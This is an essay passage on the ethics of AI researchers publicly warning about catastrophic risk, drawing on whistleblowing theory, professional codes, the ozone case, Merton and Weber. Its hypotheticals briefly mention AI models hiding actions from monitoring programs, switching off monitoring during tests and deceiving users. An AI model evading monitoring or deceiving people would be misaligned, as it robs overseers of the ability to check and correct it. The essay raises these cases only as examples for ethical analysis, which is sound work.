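Professional codes often require members to put public safety first. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires American engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". *Whistle-blowing and morality* reports that writers on engineering ethics typically hold that this duty overrides the duty to an employer. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) asks its members to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment".

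The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, has the most specific code. Under the 2018 version, members have an obligation to "report any signs of system risks that might result in harm", and whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do nothing. The code also warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", so members should first assess the situation carefully. This makes it more useful for judging forecasts, because it treats bad warnings, as well as failures to warn, as professional failings.

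A code does not obviously bind a researcher who never agreed to it. AI researchers need no license, and many belong to none of these societies. One answer is that the codes record what the public already expects of people whose work can endanger it. But their language fits a fault in an existing system better than a forecast about systems that companies may build in eight years. They also call for disclosure, which is much less than campaigning for a law.

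A duty can come from a particular job as well as from a profession. Jing's *Speaking Truth to Power?* describes Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola's theory that reporting wrongdoing is part of an employee's role, because an organization can only function if its members correct one another's failures. This is almost literally true of safety researchers at AI companies, who are hired to find dangers. Jing objects that the theory relies on organizations already being open and well run. If managers ignore the reports, the job description doesn't settle whether the researcher should take them elsewhere.

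### Complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks that theories about preventing harm misdescribe what whistleblowers do. *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (Davis, 1996) uses the example of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. Boisjoly had opposed the January 1986 launch, which killed all seven astronauts, and he later testified about it to a presidential commission. He seems clearly right to have testified, even though it was too late to save them.

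Davis therefore based the duty on complicity, meaning one's own part in a wrong. On his theory, employees must reveal what they know if they justifiably and correctly believe that their organization is doing serious wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak. The warning doesn't have to succeed, so an AI researcher wouldn't need to show that anyone will listen, which is the hardest part of the rescue argument.

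The researcher must instead show that the company is doing serious wrong, and people who agree that the risk is 10 percent disagree about that. Some think any company that imposes such a risk on people who never consented to it does wrong even if the decade passes safely, just as a drunk driver does wrong even on a night when nobody gets hurt. Others want the most careful company to lead and regard their work there as part of the remedy.

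The theory also has an odd result when a company is open about the danger. Anthropic's chief executive already publicly puts the risk at 10 percent or more, so an employee who gives the same figure reveals little and may then go back to building the same systems. If that work is wrong, the employee has a stronger reason to stop doing it than to speak publicly about it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Davis's theory covers only current insiders, so it excludes former employees usually regarded as whistleblowers, such as Jeffrey Wigand, who had worked for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. Many find this counterintuitive. A researcher who resigns may still be contributing to the company's work if it keeps using their methods.

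### A claim to know

People who may die because of a decision have some claim to a say in it, which they can't exercise if they don't know about the danger. A surgeon who thinks an operation is well worth a 1 percent risk of death must still tell the patient about the risk, because the choice is the patient's. On this view, researchers should tell the public about a 10 percent risk even if they expect the public to do nothing.

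In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) applies a related idea to state secrets. She regards leaking them as a kind of political vigilantism, but thinks it can be justified if the leaker acts with suitable restraint and reveals something the public "ought to know and deliberate about". Her argument concerns when a leak is justifiable, and we would need a further argument to conclude that a particular person must speak.

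That step is difficult because the duty to inform the public falls mainly on the institutions that create or regulate the risk. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the United States passed a law that requires companies to report the hazardous chemicals they keep, but it did not require individual chemists to inform the public. An individual's duty becomes plausible when the institution conceals something and the individual is one of the few people who could reveal it.

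The researcher also owes the public only what it has a claim to be told. That includes the fact that other informed people put the risk far lower, but not a recommendation, because the point of telling people is to let them decide.

### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a widely taught test of when employees may go public and when they must. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his original version, which he wrote for engineers worried about the safety of a product. They may go public if

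1. the product will do serious and considerable harm,
2. they have told their superiors, and
3. they have exhausted the company's internal channels, including the board of directors.

They have an obligation to do so only if, in addition,

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong, and
5. they have strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

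An AI catastrophe would easily be a serious enough harm. De George wrote of harm that the product "will" do, and a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent can't say that it will happen. But few dangerous products harm most of their users, so it is fairer to ask whether the risk is serious.

Only an insider can complete the internal steps, which work best when superiors don't yet know about the problem. Superiors at an AI company may listen, agree that the risk is 10 percent, and carry on. The researcher then has nothing left to argue about the danger, though they could argue about strategy for years. Under a later version of the test, in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, employees need to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and their own safety. This matters if the harm could occur before the researcher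 has completed every internal step.

Most forecasts fail the requirement for documents. No document could show an impartial observer that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent when experienced forecasters have looked at similar evidence and estimated a fraction of 1 percent. But a researcher may have documents that prove a narrower claim, such as that a model disabled its monitoring during a test or that the company skipped a safety check it had promised to make. The duty to disclose is strongest for these narrower claims. The researcher can then say separately, as a personal judgment, how much these facts contribute to the 10 percent estimate.

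The original version of this condition requires proof that the company's policy is wrong, whereas the later one requires only proof that the employee's "view of the threat is correct". Someone could meet the later standard with good technical evidence, but to meet the original they would also need to show what the company should have done, which is close to advocacy.

Almost nobody could meet the fifth condition for AI as a whole. If one company stopped, others might continue, and a public warning gives no assurance that any would stop. The later version relaxes this condition too, and requires only good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm without an unreasonable burden. A researcher could meet that condition if a regulator could block the release of one dangerous model, but hardly if the aim is to prevent extinction. By De George's standards, then, researchers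 are often permitted to publicize a forecast but seldom obliged to.

Some writers hold that disclosure is obligatory whenever it is permissible. *Whistle-blowing and morality* quotes an engineering ethics textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger that takes this view. De George's fifth condition has the awkward consequence that the less a company and a government listen, the weaker the duty to tell anyone becomes. It also requires strong evidence beforehand that a warning will succeed, which even the most admired scientific warning of the last century lacked.

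### Rowland, Molina and the ozone layer

In 1973 the chemist Mario Molina joined Sherwood Rowland's laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, to study what happened to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the air. Manufacturers used billions of pounds of CFCs in spray cans, air conditioners and plastic foams. People thought CFCs were harmless because they were chemically inert, according to Heartland Science.

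Rowland and Molina realized that the inertness was the problem. Since almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they gradually drift up to the ozone layer, where intense ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then attacks ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the reaction unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone shields living things from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Rowland told his wife that the work was going well "but it looks like it might be the end of the world" (The Vindicator, *There's science and there's nonsense*), and she threw out every spray can in the house.

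The two chemists published their finding in *Nature* in June 1974, and Rowland soon called publicly for a ban. RealClimate traces his best-known defense of doing so to a 1986 interview in *The New Yorker*. "What's the use of having developed a science well enough to make predictions", he asked, if people just wait for them to come true?

Rowland suffered moderate consequences. Companies that made or used CFCs disputed the science for a decade, and critics accused him of alarmism. The head of a company that made aerosol valves complained about him to his university's chancellor, and the administration asked him to explain himself. He lost most of his industrial consulting work. But he kept his professorship and laboratory, and continued to publish and testify before lawmakers.

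The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued. Panels of the US National Academy of Sciences revised their estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 7 percent in 1976 to more than 16 percent in 1979, then down to 2–4 percent in 1984. In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly 40 percent. Rowland and Molina had identified the right chemical, but nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica, where reactions on icy clouds make chlorine much more destructive.

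In 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFC production, which later amendments phased out. Scientists expect Antarctic ozone to recover to its 1980 level around 2066. Rowland and Molina shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *F. Sherwood Rowland* (2024), Rowland's outreach extended to Margaret Thatcher, Al Gore and Bill Clinton.

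Brooks (2012), in *Sherwood Rowland*, draws the less inspiring lesson that good science was not enough and it took a disaster to bring action. The thirteen years between the paper and the treaty support this. But the American ban came before anyone had reported the ozone hole, and when the hole appeared, chemists already had a mechanism to test. An early warning that fails to prevent a disaster can still shorten the argument that follows.

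In 1974 Rowland could not have shown that speaking out would work, so if De George's fifth condition is right, he had no obligation to go public. This is hard to accept, since he and Molina knew of a threat to everyone alive that no one else had recognized. More plausibly, they had a duty to publish the finding and make sure governments understood it, and Rowland's years of campaigning went beyond duty.

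His case for advocacy was also unusually good. Other chemists could measure each step of the reaction, and the remedy followed closely from the diagnosis, because only cutting CFC emissions would stop more chlorine from accumulating. Some products had simple substitutes, such as pump bottles for hairspray. AI researchers have no comparable mechanism to measure, and they disagree about whether a ban would reduce the danger or give the lead to someone more reckless. Rowland's question applies only when a science is good enough to make predictions, and critics of AI forecasts say no such science exists.

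### Objections

Some people object that a duty to warn demands too much. In *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, Boot (2022) asks whether whistleblowing is better seen as beyond the call of duty, since whistleblowers risk demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison. Tyler Shultz reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a regulator, and facing lawyers cost him and his family hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a general rule that individuals needn't make huge personal sacrifices to promote others' interests, even important ones.

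Personal risk is a good reason to excuse researchers from acts that would ruin them, but most also have safer options. Someone who can't risk appearing in a newspaper may still be able to brief an official in confidence, add their name to a joint statement or refuse to endorse a misleading one. This excuse is weakest for people with secure jobs.

Unknown researchers can add information by speaking publicly even after famous scientists have, because the number who speak helps show how widespread the concern is, as surveys of AI researchers do. A different objection is that one more voice adds nothing, since a minister who ignored Geoffrey Hinton seems unlikely to change course because of an unknown professor. But if all the unknown professors stay silent for this reason, the minister may conclude that only a few celebrities are worried.

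Psychologists have also found that people often leave emergencies to others. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. The students in the larger group could not tell whether anyone else had acted, whereas AI researchers can see that others have already warned of the danger. The objection therefore partly succeeds. It reduces what each researcher owes to something like a fair share, which may mean signing a statement and answering honestly when asked, but it does not apply when the researcher knows something new.

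Others say that responsibility lies with companies and governments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives this view considerable support. Between September and November 2025, its experts used a five-point scale to rate how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each risk. Over three rounds, they could see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and revise their own. They gave developers of general-purpose AI a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as highly. They generally gave 2 or 3 to members of the public who are affected by AI without necessarily using it, though they considered this group among the most vulnerable.

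But none of the seven categories was an individual researcher, so the ratings can't show that researchers have no duty. The rating also combined whether an actor ought to address a risk, whether it is able to, and whether it contributes to the harm. An employee might score high on contribution and low on ability. The study warns of an "accountability sink", in which responsibility that many actors share ends up belonging to none of them, and adds that competition gives companies reasons not to act on their responsibility. A government can hardly fulfill its responsibility if the people who understand the danger don't tell it because they assume it already knows.

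The last objection is that researchers may do more good by doing research. If only a few hundred people can work on controlling advanced AI, a year that one of them spends on television is a serious loss to the research. This is a strong argument against becoming a full-time campaigner but a weak one against giving a warning, which may take a day. Rowland managed both to do research and to warn the public. The objection also assumes that someone will put the research to use.

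### What the three researchers owe

These arguments support a duty to warn more readily than a duty to advocate. The arguments from special knowledge, professional duty and the public's claim to know all concern information, so a researcher has satisfied them once the information reaches people who can use it. The complicity argument may require a researcher to stop doing certain work, but not to support a particular law. Only the rescue argument could make advocacy a duty, and only for someone with good reason to think that a particular policy would reduce the danger and that their support would help it pass. Few people have good reason to believe both, and a 10 percent credence in catastrophe doesn't provide one.

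The professor has no private knowledge and no special relationship with the companies. But with tenure, they would risk little by speaking, so they can't use personal sacrifice as an excuse for silence. They owe a fair share of a task that they and their colleagues have in common. This means giving the 10 percent estimate and its grounds when journalists or officials ask, correcting false reassurances about the field, and perhaps signing a statement they agree with. If nearly all their colleagues stayed silent, that share would grow. The professor may also campaign for a ban, but they have no duty to do so.

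The company researcher has the heaviest duty, but it comes more from what they know and do at work than from the 10 percent figure. Suppose they find that a model hides its actions from a monitoring program, and that managers plan to release it anyway. They should object internally first. If this fails and their documents would convince an outsider, they have a duty to tell someone who can intervene, provided that the law and their contract let them do so without undue personal sacrifice. They might tell a regulator, and the public might never learn their name. The duty doesn't extend to arguing that governments should ban such systems or inspect them, because test results would not show which policy is right. While the researcher stays at the company, they must also not endorse assurances they don't believe.

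The assessor has something like the special relationship that the Supreme Court of California looked for in Tarasoff, because governments have asked this group to tell them about danger. The assessor must therefore make sure the assessment fully describes the evidence for catastrophe, and object if reviewers want to weaken a sentence that the evidence supports. If they lose that argument on an important point, they should refuse to sign. They have no duty to recommend a ban, because recommending one would add nothing to the warning governments asked for. They also have no more duty than the professor to announce their own 10 percent estimate elsewhere.

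## Does speaking out breach scientific disinterestedness?

Colleagues may tell a researcher who warns the public that scientists ought to be disinterested and that nobody who campaigns for an outcome can be. They usually have Robert Merton's norms in mind. Merton's 1942 essay gives this objection little support, but it contains a more serious one.

### What Merton meant

Merton wrote at a time when Nazi physicists were contrasting "Aryan" science with the supposedly inferior work of Jewish colleagues. He wanted to identify the values that science depends on. Nobody had codified them, so he inferred them from how scientists behaved, what they wrote about the scientific spirit and what made them indignant. He identified four norms, including disinterestedness. Under universalism, scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, such as agreement with observation, whatever the nationality or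 character of the person who makes it. Under "communism", which later writers often call communality, a discovery belongs to everyone and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Under organized skepticism, scientists suspend judgment until they have examined the evidence, even on subjects that a church or state holds sacred.

Merton's norm of disinterestedness concerns the "institutional control of a wide range of motives", from curiosity to concern for humanity. It does not require scientists to have no personal stake in the answer, as many people assume. Merton saw no good evidence that scientists were more honest than other people, and he thought fraud was rare in science because rivals could check results. A chemist who wants a prize and one who wants to save lives both have to publish findings that other chemists can test. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, accordingly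 treats disinterestedness as a feature of the institution and not a trait of individual scientists.

*The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* (Bray and von Storch, 2014) defines the norm more strictly than Merton did, to mean among other things that scientists "should not campaign for a particular point of view or outcome". Sherwood Rowland broke this stricter norm as soon as he called for a ban on CFCs, but he would have broken Merton's only if his wish for a ban had changed what he reported about chlorine and ozone. A doctor who publishes research on lung cancer and then urges people not to smoke would also break the stricter norm. Merton's version is easier to defend. It allows researchers to care a great deal about the outcome, provided they don't let it decide what they report.

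Another of Merton's norms, that scientists should share their findings, counts against silence. He observed that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when nobody gains by it, as when Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, left important discoveries unpublished, apparently out of modesty. An AI company that keeps an alarming test result secret for commercial reasons therefore departs from Merton's norms more plainly than an employee who talks to a newspaper.

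The more serious objection is that colleagues' checks weaken when a scientist speaks to the public, because laypeople, like the clients of a doctor or lawyer, often can't judge what an expert tells them. Merton recalled that in 1914 ninety-three German scholars, including the physicist Max Planck and the chemist Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto supporting their country's war. The signatories were authorities in their own fields, but that was no evidence of who was right in the war, and most readers had no way to separate the scholars' expertise from their political claims.

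Bray and von Storch quote the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, who held that scientists violate organized skepticism when they go to the public "for legitimation and recognition", because they bypass the judgment of qualified peers. This criticism applies to someone who takes an argument to a podcast because reviewers found flaws in it, but not to researchers who show specialists their reasoning first and tell the public which specialists disagree.

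### Commitment in practice

Ian Mitroff, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, investigated how scientists with strong commitments behave. Between 1969 and 1972, he interviewed more than 40 scientists who studied the Moon during the Apollo program, speaking to each of them four times, between missions. He asked how probable they now thought the competing theories of the Moon's origin were, and which of their colleagues would cling to a favorite theory whatever the new data showed.

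In *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, Mitroff reports that nearly all the lunar scientists he interviewed laughed at the idea of the dispassionate scientist. Several defended bias. One said that without partisans on each side, many arguments would never get a hearing, and another said that only commitment gave people the energy to overcome the physical and bureaucratic obstacles to collecting data on the Moon. The interviewees kept naming the same three colleagues, whose positions they saw as virtually unchanged over three years. They rated these three as biased, aggressive and rigid, but also as some of the most brilliant and creative people in the program.

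In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), Mitroff concluded that each of Merton's norms has an opposing counter-norm and that science seems to need both. Scientists ought to judge a claim impersonally, for example, but they also learn whose claims deserve attention. On this account, objectivity comes from committed people challenging one another's ideas.

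This only partly reassures researchers who feel strongly about catastrophe. Mitroff showed only that scientists believed commitment helped them, and he admitted that many of their reasons might be rationalizations. The contest also works only if opponents can examine the same evidence. NASA's missions supplied new data that scientists on every side of the argument could use, but when a company researcher cites a secret test, opponents can't examine it. One of Mitroff's scientists, who thought that nobody listens to neutral statements, also admitted, "The statements you make in public are actually stronger than you believe in." Other lunar scientists knew how to discount such exaggeration, but the public would take it at face value.

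Later surveys suggest that scientists admire Merton's norms more than they follow them. In *Normative dissonance in science*, Anderson, Martinson and De Vries surveyed 3,247 American scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health. Most endorsed the norms, but on average they thought other scientists' behavior was closer to the counter-norms.

Disinterestedness has the weakest support of Merton's four norms. Brooker and Allum (2024), in *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, analyzed answers from 39,699 researchers, most of them in Europe. A small majority thought that researchers should at least sometimes change their interests to get funding, and many accepted that personal beliefs should sometimes influence intellectual work. Researchers who gave these answers don't necessarily reject disinterestedness, because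 "intellectual work" includes choosing a topic. A researcher who studies AI deception out of fear of it, and reports every result, has not breached Merton's norm.

Brooker (2026), in *Why researchers cut corners*, tried to measure the norms separately in a survey of 3,050 researchers, but answers to the questions about disinterestedness didn't correlate well enough to form a scale. One might expect this if Merton was right that disinterestedness belongs to institutions. Brooker also found that people who cared more about fame, esteem and achieving social or political goals admitted to a slightly larger number of questionable practices, such as leaving out citations that contradict their own findings. People who were keen to prove theories wrong, including their own, admitted to slightly fewer. The respondents were volunteers, and the first result doesn't separate the desire for fame and esteem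 from social or political goals. Still, it gives researchers who want to change the world a reason to take precautions.

### Interests on every side

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) uses the ethicist David Resnik's definition of a conflict of interest, a situation in which a secondary interest tends to bias a person's judgment about a primary one. Almost everyone who speaks publicly about AI catastrophe has a conflict in this sense, but a person can have one without having done anything wrong.

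Employees of AI companies who own shares before the coming stock listings have a conflict of interest even if they never speak publicly, because their silence can protect the share price.

Many safety researchers outside the companies depend on donors who take extinction seriously. Jecker and colleagues connect this funding with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use the best available evidence to do as much good as possible, and with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They also mention Elon Musk's gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on existential risk. A researcher on such a grant who concluded that the risk was negligible would undermine the case for their own funding.

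Reputation among friends and colleagues can matter as much as money. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) discusses an ethnography of the AI safety community that found close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust. A researcher may lose standing in that community by putting the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, or in a skeptical university department by putting it at 10 percent.

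Skeptics have interests as well. A professor who has told journalists for ten years that extinction is science fiction would be embarrassed to say otherwise. A skeptical executive may own as many shares as a worried one, and would benefit if governments decided that AI needed little regulation. Scholars who study bias or surveillance compete with extinction researchers for grants and attention.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

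Many AI executives and scientists signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Writing in Undark, the law professor Ryan Calo asked why the people building and profiting from the technology were leading the alarm. He believed that most of the signers were sincere, but thought the statement suited the industry. He argued that discussing a hypothetical disaster costs companies less than fixing present harms such as biased decisions, lost jobs and energy use. He also argued that "doomsaying is great marketing", because buyers will assume that a technology powerful enough to end the world is worth having, and governments will not want a rival country to have it first.

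Jecker and colleagues similarly object that headlines about extinction draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, especially disadvantaged groups, and that the technology companies and effective altruists who dominate the discussion don't represent humanity. They still want existential risk to be taken seriously alongside these problems, so their disagreement with many of the people who warn about it is over how much attention it should get.

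The simplest reply is that a claim can be true even if it profits the person who makes it. This reply works better among scientists than with the public. Merton's universalism requires scientists to ignore the speaker's motives and examine the evidence, but members of the public often can't examine the evidence, so they have good reason to ask who is speaking and what that person stands to gain.

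Whether the marketing charge is plausible also depends on what the speaker wants done. Calo expected that action on extinction would amount to vague papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. That was a reasonable suspicion about a statement that named no policy. The charge is much harder to believe about a researcher who wants governments to stop companies from training more powerful systems, which would cost the industry far more than an audit for bias. One reader of Calo's essay pointed out that not developing AI would also prevent the present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the surge in investment.

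Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint about distraction in experiments with more than 10,000 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but remained just as worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about readers, but it doesn't show how legislators divide their time or how foundations divide their money, where the competition that Calo describes is more likely.

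The charge is a reason to scrutinize executives who predict disaster and then ask for light regulation. It has little force against a professor who owns no shares, or against anyone who asks for measures that would hurt the industry.

### Warnings that cost the speaker money

Some people argue instead that a warning deserves more belief when it costs the speaker money. American courts apply similar reasoning to secondhand statements. They normally exclude these statements, but sometimes admit one that so damaged the interests of the person who made it that a reasonable person would have said it only if they believed it.

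That reasoning supports the speaker's sincerity, but a sincere person can still be wrong. Suppose a listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, then hears a warning from an employee who gave up a fortune to deliver it, and the sacrifice removes all doubt about the employee's honesty. The listener still has to judge how reliable beliefs like the employee's are. Suppose 60 percent of researchers in that position would come to fear a catastrophe if one were coming, and 40 percent would fear it even if none were. The employee's fear is then 1.5 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming. This raises the odds of catastrophe from 1 to 9 to 1.5 to 9, and the probability from 10 percent to about 14 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why even a large sacrifice should move a listener only modestly when the speaker is making a forecast.

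Sacrifice matters much more when the speaker reports something they saw. If an employee says that a model switched off its monitoring and that managers hid the result, the main doubt is whether the employee is lying or confused. A large personal sacrifice makes lying much less likely.

People who give up money can also still have other interests. Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached a mass audience, surrendered his shares, but anyone who does this may still gain fame, admiration or a new career. Sacrifice is also a sign of commitment, and Mitroff's most committed scientists changed their views least as the data came in. The argument should apply to both sides, so a safety researcher who risks a grant by announcing that the danger is smaller than expected deserves the same extra credit as an employee who risks a fortune by announcing that it is larger.

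### What to disclose

A researcher who warns the public should state any financial interest in the companies or in their competitors, including shares that they can't yet sell. They should say who pays for their research and whether that funding depends on a belief in the danger. They should also mention any policy they favor, since hiding it would be what Pielke calls stealth issue advocacy. The company researcher might say:

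"I work on safety at this company and own shares that could be worth several years' salary. I have seen test results I am not free to show you. I want governments to require outside testing, and I wanted it before I saw these results."

The professor's statement would be shorter, but it should still mention consulting work and grants. The assessor can give these details to the body that runs the assessment, and that body should publish them.

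Disclosure alone doesn't remove bias, and it can make matters worse. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar and earned more if those people's estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive suggested higher values than those who didn't, and their listeners didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Researchers therefore also need safeguards in the research itself.

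Navaie proposes a detailed code of eight principles for AI safety research. Researchers would register their plans before an experiment, report failures as well as successes, and arrange for an independent team to try to disprove any major safety claim. They would disclose their funding and any access to models or data that outsiders trying to repeat the work wouldn't have. For sensitive material, the code offers four levels of release: full publication, publication with parts removed, access for approved outsiders, and delayed release with an immediate announcement that the material exists. The last two would help a company researcher who can't publish a test but can ask the company to let outsiders see it.

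Navaie scored eight influential papers against the code, from 0 to 2 on each principle. All eight scored 0 on the principle that covers full reporting, conflicts of interest and the correction of errors. The papers weren't a random sample, one person did most of the scoring, and doubtful cases received the lower score, so the result justifies further study but doesn't measure the whole field. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but three of the four groups averaged 0.75 or 1, so this statement doesn't meet the code's own requirement that authors match their claims to their evidence. Nobody has yet tested whether research that follows the code is more reliable.

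The code applies to research papers and fits public warnings less well. For exploratory claims, it requires only that researchers label them as conjecture, disclose conflicts and list uncertainties, but a claim that will justify a government's decision must meet all eight principles. A 10 percent estimate of catastrophe has exploratory evidence behind it, but its intended use makes it critical. Nobody could meet the full requirements for such an estimate, since no independent team can repeat it as an experiment. The sensible course is to apply the lighter requirements to the forecast and the full ones to any test result the researcher offers in support of it.

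### Keeping advocacy out of the results

A researcher's values may reasonably lead them to study catastrophe, but they need to choose questions that could also produce reassuring answers. Someone who tests whether a model can be pushed into deceiving its users should also test how often it deceives them in ordinary use. Before running either test, they should write down what result would lower their concern and commit to publishing it as prominently as a worrying one. A colleague who doubts the danger should review the plan before the tests begin. If the researcher also campaigns for a law, someone who isn't campaigning for it should decide which results go into the summary.

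Certain patterns suggest that these precautions have failed. The researcher may have left several reassuring results unpublished, or may stop projects early only when the first findings look harmless. Skeptical collaborators may have stopped working with them. They may have written the press release before they had the data. The clearest sign is a recommendation that stays the same whatever the results. For example, a researcher might call for a ban when a model fails a safety test, then call for the same ban when the next model passes because it must have been hiding something. A model may indeed hide its behavior, but a researcher who believes this should say before the test that a pass won't change their mind.

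## Where does expert knowledge end and political judgment begin?

A researcher can report every test result honestly and still mislead people by recommending a policy as though the tests had proved it right. Max Weber gave two lectures relevant to this mistake, one on what a scholar's knowledge can settle and the other on what people take on when they try to change what governments do.

### What Weber let science do

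Weber delivered *Science as a Vocation* to students in Munich on November 7, 1917, according to Keith Tribe's *Max Weber's "Science as a Vocation"* (2018), and published it in 1919. He objected to politics in the lecture hall partly because students can't answer back, and told prophets and demagogues to go out into the streets and "speak where criticism is possible". His deeper reason was that ultimate values conflict and science cannot rank them. With Germany and France at war, he said he did not know how anyone could decide "scientifically" between the value of French and German culture.

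He also thought that letting the facts "speak for themselves" was the most unfair way to put a political position to students, presumably because the professor has chosen the facts.

This rule still allows scholars to tell people what means they would need to reach a given end and what side effects those means would have, leaving them to decide whether the end justifies the means. Scholars can also work out which basic values a position follows from, and so whether a person's views are consistent. Weber thought a teacher's primary task was to make students recognize "inconvenient" facts, those that count against their own party's opinions.

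An AI researcher could explain to a legislator that anyone who refuses to accept a 10 percent chance of extinction can't also let companies keep building more capable systems before someone learns to control them. The researcher could add that stopping would delay medical discoveries. If the legislator had voted to close a power station over a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster, the researcher could ask why a yearly chance of 1 in 100 is tolerable when it comes from AI. A researcher who favors a ban should also volunteer the fact least convenient for that view, that experienced forecasters put the risk far lower.

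Weber accepted that scholars could take part in politics. By 1917 he was campaigning for universal suffrage and a stronger parliament, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and after Germany's defeat he ran unsuccessfully for parliament as a liberal. In a line Tribe quotes, he described himself as born for the pen and the speaker's platform, not for the lectern. Value freedom, as he practiced it, separates the roles of scholar and political advocate but allows one person to fill both. A professor may explain the risk in a lecture and call for a ban at a rally, but may not tell the rally that science requires the ban.

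Expert knowledge and political judgment are harder to separate than Weber suggested because, as Rudner and Douglas argued, values also affect how much evidence a scientist demands before making a claim. But people can still break a political argument into parts and ask what would support each one.

### An argument for a ban, line by line

Many people who fear AI reason roughly as follows:

1. AI development carries a 10 percent risk of human extinction within ten years.
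2. That risk is unacceptable given the benefits.
3. A ban on training more capable systems would reduce the risk.
4. Governments could enforce the ban.
5. Therefore, governments should ban the training of more capable systems.

AI expertise bears most directly on the 10 percent estimate. Machine-learning researchers know how quickly systems are improving, how they misbehave in tests and how well the methods for controlling them work. But the estimate is also partly a forecast about people. Suppose a researcher reaches it by multiplying a 50 percent chance that some company will release an extremely capable system by a 20 percent chance that humanity would then lose control of it and die out. Technical training helps mainly with the 20 percent. The 50 percent depends on investors, executives and governments, whom a political journalist may understand better.

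Whether the risk is unacceptable is a value judgment. Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure could accept a gamble that the parent of a healthy child would refuse, without either being wrong about the facts. People also disagree about whether the loss of future generations makes extinction worse than the same number of deaths without extinction, and about whether companies may impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. AI researchers have no more or less authority on these questions than anyone else.

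Assessing whether a ban would reduce the risk requires several kinds of knowledge. AI researchers can judge whether dangerous systems will always require huge data centers or whether better methods will soon make smaller ones sufficient. Political scientists and diplomats are better placed to judge whether rival countries would join the ban or use it to catch up.

The size of the reduction in risk also matters. Suppose a ten-year ban would delay treatments that would have saved 10 million people a year, so that 100 million people would die over the decade. In a world of 8 billion people, lowering the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent would prevent 400 million expected deaths, but lowering it to 9 percent would prevent only 80 million. In either case, a campaigner could truthfully say that the ban reduces the risk. These figures are invented, and the calculation counts every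 death equally, which is a value judgment.

Enforcement is mostly a question for political science and law. Engineers can say whether inspectors could detect a hidden data center from its electricity use, but not whether governments would admit the inspectors or punish a powerful country that cheated.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Some other policy, such as compulsory testing by outsiders, might reduce the risk as much with fewer drawbacks. So the argument needs a fifth premise, that no available alternative is better. A researcher who is 80 percent sure of each of the five premises, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be only about 33 percent sure that all five are true. They might still want a ban as a precaution, but they should not speak about it with as much confidence as they have in their own test results.

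A researcher can support a ban and still respect these differences. They might say that their work supports the risk estimate, that they personally find such a risk intolerable, and that they rely on a named arms control specialist for the claim about enforcement.

### Whether silence about remedies makes the danger seem small

Some people reply that this kind of restraint defeats the warning. Listeners judge a danger partly by how the person describing it behaves. If an expert says there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will die and then declines to say what anyone should do, listeners may conclude that the expert doesn't believe it. Similarly, a doctor who told a patient about a tumor but refused to discuss treatment would seem callous or unsure of the diagnosis.

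Weber's lecture helps explain why doctors may recommend treatment. Practical work usually starts from a given goal, and doctors take it for granted that they should preserve life and reduce suffering. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, so one could argue that AI researchers also start from a given goal and need only name the means.

The comparison with doctors fails at two points. Doctors have studied treatments and seen how patients respond to them, but few AI researchers have studied bans. And people who all want to survive still differ over what they would give up for a somewhat better chance of survival, just as some patients refuse chemotherapy.

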